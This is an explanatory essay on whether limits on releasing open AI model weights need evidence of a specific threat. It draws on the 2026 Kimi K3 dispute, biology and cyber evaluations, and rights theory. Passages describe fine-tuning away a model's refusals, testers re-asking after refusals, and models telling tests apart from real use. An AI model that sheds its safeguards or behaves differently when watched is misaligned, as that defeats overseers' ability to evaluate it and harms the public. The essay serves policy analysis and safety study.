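# Whether limits on releasing dangerous AI model weights require evidence of a specific threat

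## What is being limited, and what would count as a specific threat?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it outputs. If a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. Some open-weight models may become capable enough to help people do serious harm, and governments have begun to ask whether they should limit a release preemptively, before it has hurt anyone. Opponents often reply that a government should first show a specific threat. That phrase can refer to several kinds of evidence, and a regulator may have one kind without the others.

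### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Most people use a large model through its developer's servers. They type a request into an app, or their software sends one through an API (an interface that lets programs call the model), and they receive only the answer. The developer keeps the weights and can read requests and answers, close an abusive account and fix a fault for every user at once.

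Open weights let people copy the model itself. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Anyone with enough disk space can keep a complete copy and, with enough hardware, run it without Moonshot's knowledge.

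The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models, from a model that outsiders cannot use to one whose weights, code and data anyone may reuse without conditions. Many models that the press calls "open source" fall short of the most open level because their developers release the weights but withhold the training code and data.

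Nobody can undo a release, because copies on other machines survive even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes the file. Bengio and colleagues still count deletion as a significant barrier for casual misusers. Willison observed that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights came out, so Moonshot could not have reversed the release the next morning. Licence terms do not stop people who ignore them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points to Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, when restrictions on who could use the weights proved hard to enforce.

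By default, the developer also can't see the requests sent to a downloaded copy, whether it runs on the user's own machines, in a rented general-purpose cloud, or with a company that specialises in hosting models. Kapoor and colleagues add that specialised hosts know which models they serve, so a developer could work with them to catch some abuse. Releasing the weights also weakens safeguards. A closed provider can put filters around its model, but these run on its servers and don't come with the weights. A downloaded copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but people who can train the model further can remove the refusals.

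These losses are a matter of degree. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model can also wear down its refusals, so closed access does not guarantee that safeguards will hold. Large open models, meanwhile, get some protection from their size. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that retraining or even running the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill. They add that this protection may not last, because one well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and republish the altered model for everyone else.

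### From a duty to test to a ban

A government that wants to act before a release has a range of tools. From mildest to strictest, they are:

1. A duty to test. The developer must examine the model for certain dangers and report the results, but may then publish.
2. A delay. The weights stay private for a set period, for instance while software makers repair flaws that the model has found.
3. Staged access. Vetted testers get the model first, a wider group follows through an API, and the weights come last.
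4. A licence. The developer may publish only once an authority has agreed, and the authority can refuse.
5. A ban. Nobody may publish models of a certain class, whatever the tests of a particular one show.

The ranking is rough, because a two-year delay burdens a developer more than a licence that arrives in a week, and a duty to test becomes a licence requirement if a failed test blocks publication. Companies also take some of these measures without being legally required to. Tse and colleagues, a team that includes Z.AI staff, report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened broader access and the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

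It also matters whom the rule binds. All five tools above bind the publisher. A country can instead forbid its own companies to use a foreign model, which may keep them from using it but leaves the weights on the internet for everyone else. Much of the argument in Washington in 2026 was about bans of this kind.

### Four grades of evidence

Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of Alder, a hypothetical model that writes and tests software. A regulator might have any of four grades of evidence about Alder.

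The weakest evidence is a general forecast, an argument or trend suggesting that models of some kind will be dangerous. In Alder's case, it could be a chart showing that each generation of coding models breaks into more practice networks than the last. Alder belongs to the next generation, and nobody has tested it yet.

Measured capability means test results showing that this particular model can do something dangerous. For example, testers give Alder, with its refusals disabled, a replica of a hospital's network, and it takes control of the network in 14 of 20 attempts.

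An identified attacker is a known person or group with the intent and means to misuse the model. For example, the police might intercept messages in which an extortion gang that has rented hardware and attacked hospitals before plans to download Alder on the day it is released.

Documented harm is injury or damage already traced to this model or one like it. For example, investigators might establish that a hospital lost its patient records to an attack by a copy of Alder or a similar earlier model.

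The 14 successful break-ins in the test are specific evidence about Alder, and they would remain so even if no criminal had ever heard of it. The intercepted messages are specific evidence about a gang, which would be worth watching even if Alder were useless to it. A person who asks for "a specific threat" may mean either kind of evidence, and a higher grade does not always include the ones below it. The remedies also differ, because an arrest would deal with the gang but leave Alder's ability available to whoever downloads the weights next.

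Security researchers often use "threat" in a looser sense, to describe a type of attacker. Kapoor and colleagues ask an analyst to begin by naming the form of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what sort of actor would do so with what resources, since an individual hacker and a state-sponsored team work differently. This description gives a regulator more information than a test score, but much less than the name of a particular attacker.

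Alder's published weights cannot have hurt anyone before their release, so a government that requires documented harm from those very weights can only punish afterwards. The words "or one like it" loosen this requirement but create a dispute over what counts as similar. A developer may also sell access before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 for about ten days, and misuse could surface in that period. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

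### Marginal risk, and who has to prove what

Whether publishing Alder makes anyone less safe depends on its marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make possible. Even 14 break-ins out of 20 would not show such a risk without a comparison. Alder adds little on this task if an open model from last year manages 13 of the 20, but it may add a great deal if the best tool already in circulation manages none.

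Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining assumptions. They checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They took this as a gap in the evidence and did not claim that the six were wrong. They also did not offer the list as a rule for deciding on releases, since it leaves out the benefits of openness and any danger nobody has yet thought of.

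The choice of baseline can predetermine the answer. Almost every new release looks like a small step when compared with the latest open model. Bengio and colleagues warn that small steps compound: if each of ten releases raised some risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the risk would end up about 63 per cent higher, though no single release had looked alarming.

The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. The standard of proof determines how strong that evidence must be. Suppose Alder's testers cannot tell whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report a similar situation in 2025, when several companies could not rule out such help and released their models with additional safeguards. Alder's weights would be released if the government bears the burden and withheld if the developer does. The standard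 can soften either rule. A rule that lets the government block a release on reasonable suspicion might stop more releases than one that requires developers to prove safety but only by showing that serious harm is unlikely.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July 2026 as a service on its own servers and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscribers after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price.

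American officials were soon considering restrictions. The options in July included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' makers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had already weighed several restrictions the year before. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, in effect cutting off American access without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials wary of regulation stopped those efforts.

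Some officials feared cyberattacks. Others, including the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's closed model Fable by large-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the same officials defending open weights in general. A charge of theft can be specific without being evidence of danger, since it would be just as serious if K3 were harmless.

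On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They consider prohibition the wrong response, arguing that open models widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic, according to the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

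The letter is vague about what evidence would justify a restriction. The signatories urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" without saying when a restriction stops being premature. They use the phrase "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" to praise what openness makes possible, although on its own it sounds like a demand for documented harm. The same sentence welcomes evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which measure what a model can do. The signatories take no position on a duty to test.

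Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses. He was more worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. He wanted tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation to counter that threat, and mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to counter misuse. He also disputed the signatories' claim that broad access favours defenders, arguing that in biology an attacker might work quickly while a defence takes years. He thought tests rather than assumptions should settle such questions.

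Both sides rejected a ban, but they disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory and how much to presume about its results. Amodei did not say in the post what should happen to a model that fails, so it is unclear whether he was proposing the mildest of the five limits or something close to a licence. In August, by contrast, the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

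Commentators saw commercial motives both for opposing restrictions on Chinese models and for supporting them. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, that the software company Replit builds on other firms' models and gains from cheap ones, and that OpenAI may fear officials deciding which models it can offer. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. But Anthropic and OpenAI also face price pressure from Chinese rivals, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. The New York Times reported that both companies had lobbied privately for restrictions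 on Chinese models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei denied that his goal was protection from competition. These motives are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they cannot show which claims are true.

Three positions on what evidence is needed are still in dispute. The first is that a government may limit a release only when it has specific evidence of a threat, which on the strictest reading means an identified attacker or documented harm. The second is that tests of the model are enough, even without an identified attacker. Amodei's proposal leans toward this position, as does Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, which suggests that access to the American market could depend on passing safety assessments. The third is that the developer must show that a release is safe before making it. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, adopted a version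 of this rule for itself in December 2026. Inc. Russia reports that if one of DeepSeek's models matches the leading closed systems in a dangerous field, the company must confirm a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights.

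## What does the evidence show about the danger of open-weight releases?

The strength of the evidence varies widely by danger. There are documented cases of people using open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. In biology, language models beat experts on written tests, but the largest laboratory trial so far did not find that they helped beginners finish the work. In cybersecurity, government testers have measured the abilities of particular open models, and one of the newest has broken through an entire practice network without human help.

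### Sexual imagery

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps for judging marginal risk to two kinds of misuse and found that fake sexual images were the more serious. The example also shows that the method takes a lot of work.

An analyst first identifies the threat, which here is that individuals or online groups alter photographs of people they know, or of public figures, to make them sexually explicit. The second step is to assess the risk that existed without open models, which was already considerable. People had misused Photoshop this way for years, and by 2020 users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram, which relied on older techniques, had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The third step is to list existing defences. Platforms can remove such pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them, but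 the software that makes them runs on ordinary consumer devices.

The analyst looks for what open models add only at the fourth step, and in this case they add a lot. Someone can fine-tune an open model to produce images of a specific person, then share it for people with no technical skill to use. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real incidents. At step five, they asked whether new defences could cope. Because many open image models run on a phone or a laptop, Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop the models spreading, but still feasible to act against versions tailored for abuse and against the images themselves. The last step is to state the assumptions. They assumed that people would keep misusing the models already released, however well developers protected future ones.

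Kapoor and colleagues wrote of "vast amounts" of this imagery but did not count it. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found that the harm was well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity were still limited. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that the volume of AI-made sexual images of children might overwhelm the police who investigate them.

Documented harm of this kind does not settle whether a regulator should limit a new model. It is evidence about image generators, not about whether a text model such as Kimi K3 can break into a network. Even a limit on new image models might not help much, because the old ones still work and nobody can recall them. The limit would do the most good if the next model made the abuse noticeably easier or more convincing, and somebody would have to test whether it did.

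### Biology

Test results make the danger look serious. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That finding covers leading models in general, not open ones specifically. It also doesn't establish whether a beginner with a chatbot could do basic laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

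Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received safety training but had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Together, these tasks model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence.

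In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI help cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because the researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that the models were useless. The smaller results mildly suggest that AI helped. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent, just short of statistical significance) and did so about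 six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is separate from the earlier one, although the upper ends of their intervals match. The researchers infer that average effects much above 2.6-fold are unlikely. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

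The participants' experience helps explain the modest benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and a beginner may not notice these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

All of this is indirect evidence about open weights, because the participants used closed models. The models' safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests) were switched off, though, which resembles what someone gets from a downloaded model. Open models have also improved since the trial. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged an open model of June 2026 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released months after the trial ended (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Hong and colleagues caution against treating their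 numbers as a worst case.

Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that it could comply without losing its general abilities. They then trained it to use a web browser and to solve biology problems, including protocols with planted errors.

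They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It generally scored higher than the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. Its clearest lead over them was on a new set of troubleshooting questions that OpenAI had commissioned. In further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols.

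Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without advancing the frontier much. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to that decision.

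OpenAI was judging its own product, which is a reason for some caution. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models. This exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, so if anything it supports the claim that the release added little. But it also leaves unclear how dangerous the models already in circulation were.

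The two studies concern different attackers, so their results should not be combined. Hong and colleagues studied beginners who chatted with ordinary models in a real laboratory. Wallace and colleagues simulated a well-funded engineering team, but tested the resulting model only with written questions. Neither study shows what a trained biologist could do in a laboratory with a specially trained open model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave the attacker vague and that testers should specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. Such a profile describes a possible attacker but is not evidence that one exists, and neither study identifies an actual attacker.

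There is less evidence about the open models of 2026. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI scored only willingness and detail, not whether the answers were correct. A model that readily gave wrong instructions would do badly on this test of safeguards but be of little use to a terrorist. So the evidence of capability in biology comes mostly from an older open model that stayed below the developer's threshold, and the worry about newer ones is closer to a general forecast. Wallace and colleagues themselves forecast that even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

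### Cyberattacks

The second misuse Kapoor and colleagues examined in 2024 was the automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They said this conclusion depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on more capable models not shifting the balance dramatically towards attack.

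Models have become much more capable since then. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for hacking in 2025, it improved little, and neither it nor o3 could get through any of five simulated networks without hints. By July 2026, AISI was testing open models on what sounds like a harder exercise, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, got about a third of the way through on average. GLM-5.2 also matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 narrower tasks, which ranged from those suited to a technically minded novice to those requiring deep expertise.

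AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. An attempt on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two closed models from Anthropic. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but at that price an attacker could afford many attempts.

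*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 went further, reaching step 17 on average and completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack six and seven times out of ten. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.

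The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. A real company may be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had built in for the attacker. The institutes called their results preliminary because the way K3 was hosted limited the tests they could run.

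The assessment first appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and was updated in August. Officials therefore had at least some measurements of the model's capabilities while Moonshot could still have held the weights back. Moonshot went ahead with the release, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes.

K3's marginal risk depends on what it adds to the tools a criminal can already use, which are older open models and closed models with safeguards that may block his requests or get him reported. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so K3's distance from the best closed models is the wrong measure of marginal risk. K3 could add a good deal even though it is weaker than those models. How much depends on how well the closed models' safeguards hold up, which the K3 tests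 did not measure.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why refusals are a poor protection in cybersecurity. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve much the same skills without the stated purpose. Security professionals have good reasons to write attack code, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals in place, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

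It is harder to establish whether attackers are using open models in real attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations, but these analyses cover AI in general. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, an attack tool that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and runs on private machines, but does not identify the model behind it. These reports make misuse of open models plausible but do not tie a particular attack to one. The evidence of measured capability is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology because taking over a simulated network is closer to a real attack than answering a question about viruses is to making one.

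### When small steps add up

K3 was a modest advance over GLM-5.2, which came out about a month earlier. It completed six more steps on the simulated network and scored eight points higher on ExploitBench. A few of those points may reflect differences between test runs, since CAISI's earlier assessment had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on that benchmark. A regulator who considered only what K3 added to the last open model might have allowed its release, and might do the same with K3's successor.

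Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk compound over successive releases. If each release raises the risk by 5 per cent, the risk is 63 per cent higher after ten releases and has more than doubled by the fifteenth. Wallace and colleagues accept this point in their account of gpt-oss. They advise developers to also consider the absolute level of risk, so that a series of releases doesn't reach a dangerous level without any single clear jump.

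This is a sound objection to a moving baseline, but it does not show that the total risk is large. If the original chance of some catastrophe in a year was one in a million, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent bring it to 1.63 in a million. The calculation also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the same risk by 5 per cent between releases, the two effects almost cancel, since 1.05 times 0.95 is just under 1. However, the risk may not rise in equal steps. An unskilled criminal may get little use from a model that completes half of an attack but a great deal from one that completes all of it, so a small gain in test scores could produce a large jump in risk.

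A regulator can avoid the problem by comparing every new model with the same fixed point, such as the tools available before the first release in the series. The drawback is that the tenth developer may be refused because of a total risk to which nine earlier developers contributed, and that refusal does nothing about the nine models already released. This is still better than a method under which no release ever counts as too risky.

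### What defenders gain

Open models also reduce some risks. AISI points out that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer, and can rely on a model that no provider will change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that when more people can examine a model, they are more likely to find harmful flaws, though there is no guarantee.

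Examples of AI helping defenders are easy to find, but they don't necessarily show a benefit of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models extended OSS-Fuzz, a tool that looks for bugs in widely used software. Bengio and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google system that reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit an unknown flaw in 2025. If defenders could do the same job with a closed model, publishing the weights would help them little, so the test of marginal risk should apply to benefits as well.

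Open models can help defenders when closed models refuse. Hugging Face, for example, used one for defensive work after closed models had refused to help. Analysing an attack can look much like preparing one, so a provider that blocks dangerous-looking requests will also block some defenders. One case does not show how often this happens, and providers of closed models might also have solved the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version.

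It is not settled whether defenders gain more than attackers. Zhang notes that a defender must guard every way in while an attacker needs only one, and that defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them in the systems that most need protection. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers had the advantage, at least in the short term. The answer may also depend on timing. If defenders get the best closed models first, they have some months to repair flaws before open models catch up, and AISI urges them to use that time. This is an argument for delaying some releases rather than preventing them, and it only works if organisations make the repairs.

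### Misuse that nobody sees

People who oppose limits often point out that open models have been available for years and that reports of serious harm are few. How much this shows depends on how likely we would be to hear about the harm. Developers cannot monitor how downloaded copies are used. De Gregorio explains that tracing an attack back to a particular open model is also difficult, because users can disable watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) and nobody else keeps a record of what the model did. Investigators who find a hacked server may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used.

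Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that criminals have or haven't used Alder, the imaginary coding model from the previous section, in an attack this year. If investigators would trace such an attack to Alder only one time in ten, a year without reports should lower the regulator's estimate from 50 per cent to about 47. If Alder were closed and its provider caught four misuses in five, a year without reports should lower the estimate to about 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a good record is much weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

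Governments can also delay publishing test results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A regulator would therefore be wrong to treat a passed test as proof of safety.

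If investigators cannot trace attacks to open models, they have no grounds for blaming those models or for assuming that hidden misuse is widespread. Some kinds of misuse are easier to detect than others. Fake sexual images circulate and victims come across them, which is partly why that harm is the best documented. A deliberately caused epidemic would be hard to miss, even if nobody could say which model had helped, so the absence of one is decent evidence that open models have not yet enabled one, but weak evidence about next year's models. A lack of documented cases is least informative for ordinary computer break-ins and extortion, where attacks are common anyway and the attacker's tools leave few traces. This is also the area where the measured abilities of open models have grown most clearly.

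## Does a right to bodily security justify limits on risk alone?

If misuse of open models can go unnoticed until something terrible happens, a government that waits for proof of harm may leave people unprotected. Supporters of early limits can appeal here to a right to bodily security, and their argument runs as follows:

1. People have a right not to be killed or injured.
2. The state must protect that right, including against private attackers.
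3. When a single event could kill very many people, protection that begins after the event comes too late.
4. So the state may limit an act because of the risk it creates, before the act has harmed anyone.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second and third need qualifying, and the conclusion does not follow directly from them, because a state may have a duty to act early without being entitled to restrict a particular publisher's release of model weights.

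### Mill on the sale of poisons

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed a close parallel, the sale of poison, in *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that a government may take precautions against crime before anyone commits it, and that an official who sees someone evidently preparing a crime need not wait until it happens. He thought the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also buy it for useful purposes, and a ban burdens them too. Mill added that officials can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because they can describe almost any freedom as helping some criminal.

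Mill preferred labels and a register of poison sales. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, what and how much he bought, and his stated purpose. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since that would always make poison expensive and sometimes make it unobtainable for legitimate use. A register hardly hinders honest buyers and makes a poisoner who has signed it much easier to catch.

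Mill therefore required more evidence to stop a particular customer than to make every chemist keep a register. An official who stops a customer must have identified a likely attacker from signs that this customer is planning a crime, whereas a legislature that requires registers needs to know only that poison kills and that some people use it to kill.

Mill's register of poison buyers is hard to apply to open weights. A chemist meets each buyer, and the poison gets used up. A hosting site could record who downloads a model, but the first person to download it can pass copies to anyone. The nearest equivalents apply before the weights are published. They are a duty to test the model and report the results, which resembles a label, and staged access through an API, where the provider can keep records. One could conclude either that the state needs a stricter tool than Mill's or that it has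 to tolerate a risk he could have reduced easily. We can't settle which from Mill's reasoning, because he defended the register on the ground that it burdened honest buyers so little, and a ban on a useful model would burden honest users much more.

In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. He thinks that if the danger is uncertain, others should warn the man and then let him choose. Opponents of limits cannot apply this rule to model releases, because the man risks only himself, while most of the people a misused model might hurt would have had no say in its release.

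### What the state has to protect people from

The American philosopher Henry Shue gave the second premise its best-known defence in *Basic Rights* (1980). He calls a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Physical security qualifies, since a woman who expects a beating if she votes does not enjoy the right to vote. Shue also argues that respecting such a right means protecting people from those who would violate it, as well as leaving them alone. That protection requires police, courts and taxes.

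Shue wanted society to provide guarantees against standard threats, meaning serious and predictable dangers that it can do something about, rather than against every danger anyone can imagine. Extortion gangs that break into hospital networks plausibly count as a standard threat already. An epidemic that a beginner starts with a chatbot's help is harder to classify, because it would be far worse but nobody has seen one. So a defender of limits who relies on Shue still has to show that the danger is more than conceivable.

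Whether the state has a legal duty of this kind depends on the country. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the United States Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require a state to protect people from private violence. American legislatures may still choose to protect them, which is enough for the argument. European law imposes a duty, though its extent depends on the kind of protection.

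### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

The first premise concerns killing and injuring, and a release that nobody misuses does neither. A publisher could therefore object that the state is restricting someone who has wronged no one. This objection is not decisive, because speed limits also restrict drivers who would not have hit anybody, and the lives saved overall justify those limits. But the case for limiting releases would be stronger if imposing the risk were itself a wrong.

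Nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Anyone who drives to the shops gives each pedestrian on the way a minute chance of being run over, so if pedestrians had an absolute right against all risk, nobody could drive. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian Nozick (1974) could not find a principled threshold for how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. Traditional theories of natural rights did not help him, because under them even stealing a penny is a violation, so a small expected harm does not easily excuse a risk.

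One reply is that people have a right only against high risks, meaning those above some threshold. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) argues against this view and reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson, a leading theorist of rights, also considered and rejected it. In McCarthy's example, a man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. Suppose the threshold lies between those two probabilities. Using the pond then violates a right and using the river does not, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and one for the river. A threshold for each person therefore misses the kind of risk that a widely available model might create, which is small for everyone but spread over a whole population.

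McCarthy keeps the right against risk but denies that rights are absolute. If I need a little of your medicine to save my life while you are away on holiday, I may take it, though I owe you compensation afterwards. He argues that a person may likewise impose a risk if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on those who bear it, where the burden is the harm multiplied by its probability. Ordinary driving is permissible because the burden on each pedestrian is tiny. Speeding usually isn't, but it may be if the passenger is bleeding to death. This view allows everyday risks without setting a level below which risks don't count. It also means that neither the existence of a risk nor its small size for each person is enough to settle whether a release is permissible.

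McCarthy compares a man whose Sunday drive gives his neighbour a one-in-a-million risk of death with a man who plays Russian roulette on the neighbour, using a gun with a million chambers. The odds and the pleasure are the same, yet many people would forbid only the second. McCarthy suggests that the gunman's intention makes the difference. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) takes another approach, distinguishing how probable a harm is from how far it would depart from the normal course of events. The gun going off would need no special explanation, whereas a fatal crash on a quiet road usually has one, such as a burst tyre. On this approach, a low-probability harm is not always a small risk. This might matter for a model that can break into networks, because a criminal's use of it in an attack would need no special explanation.

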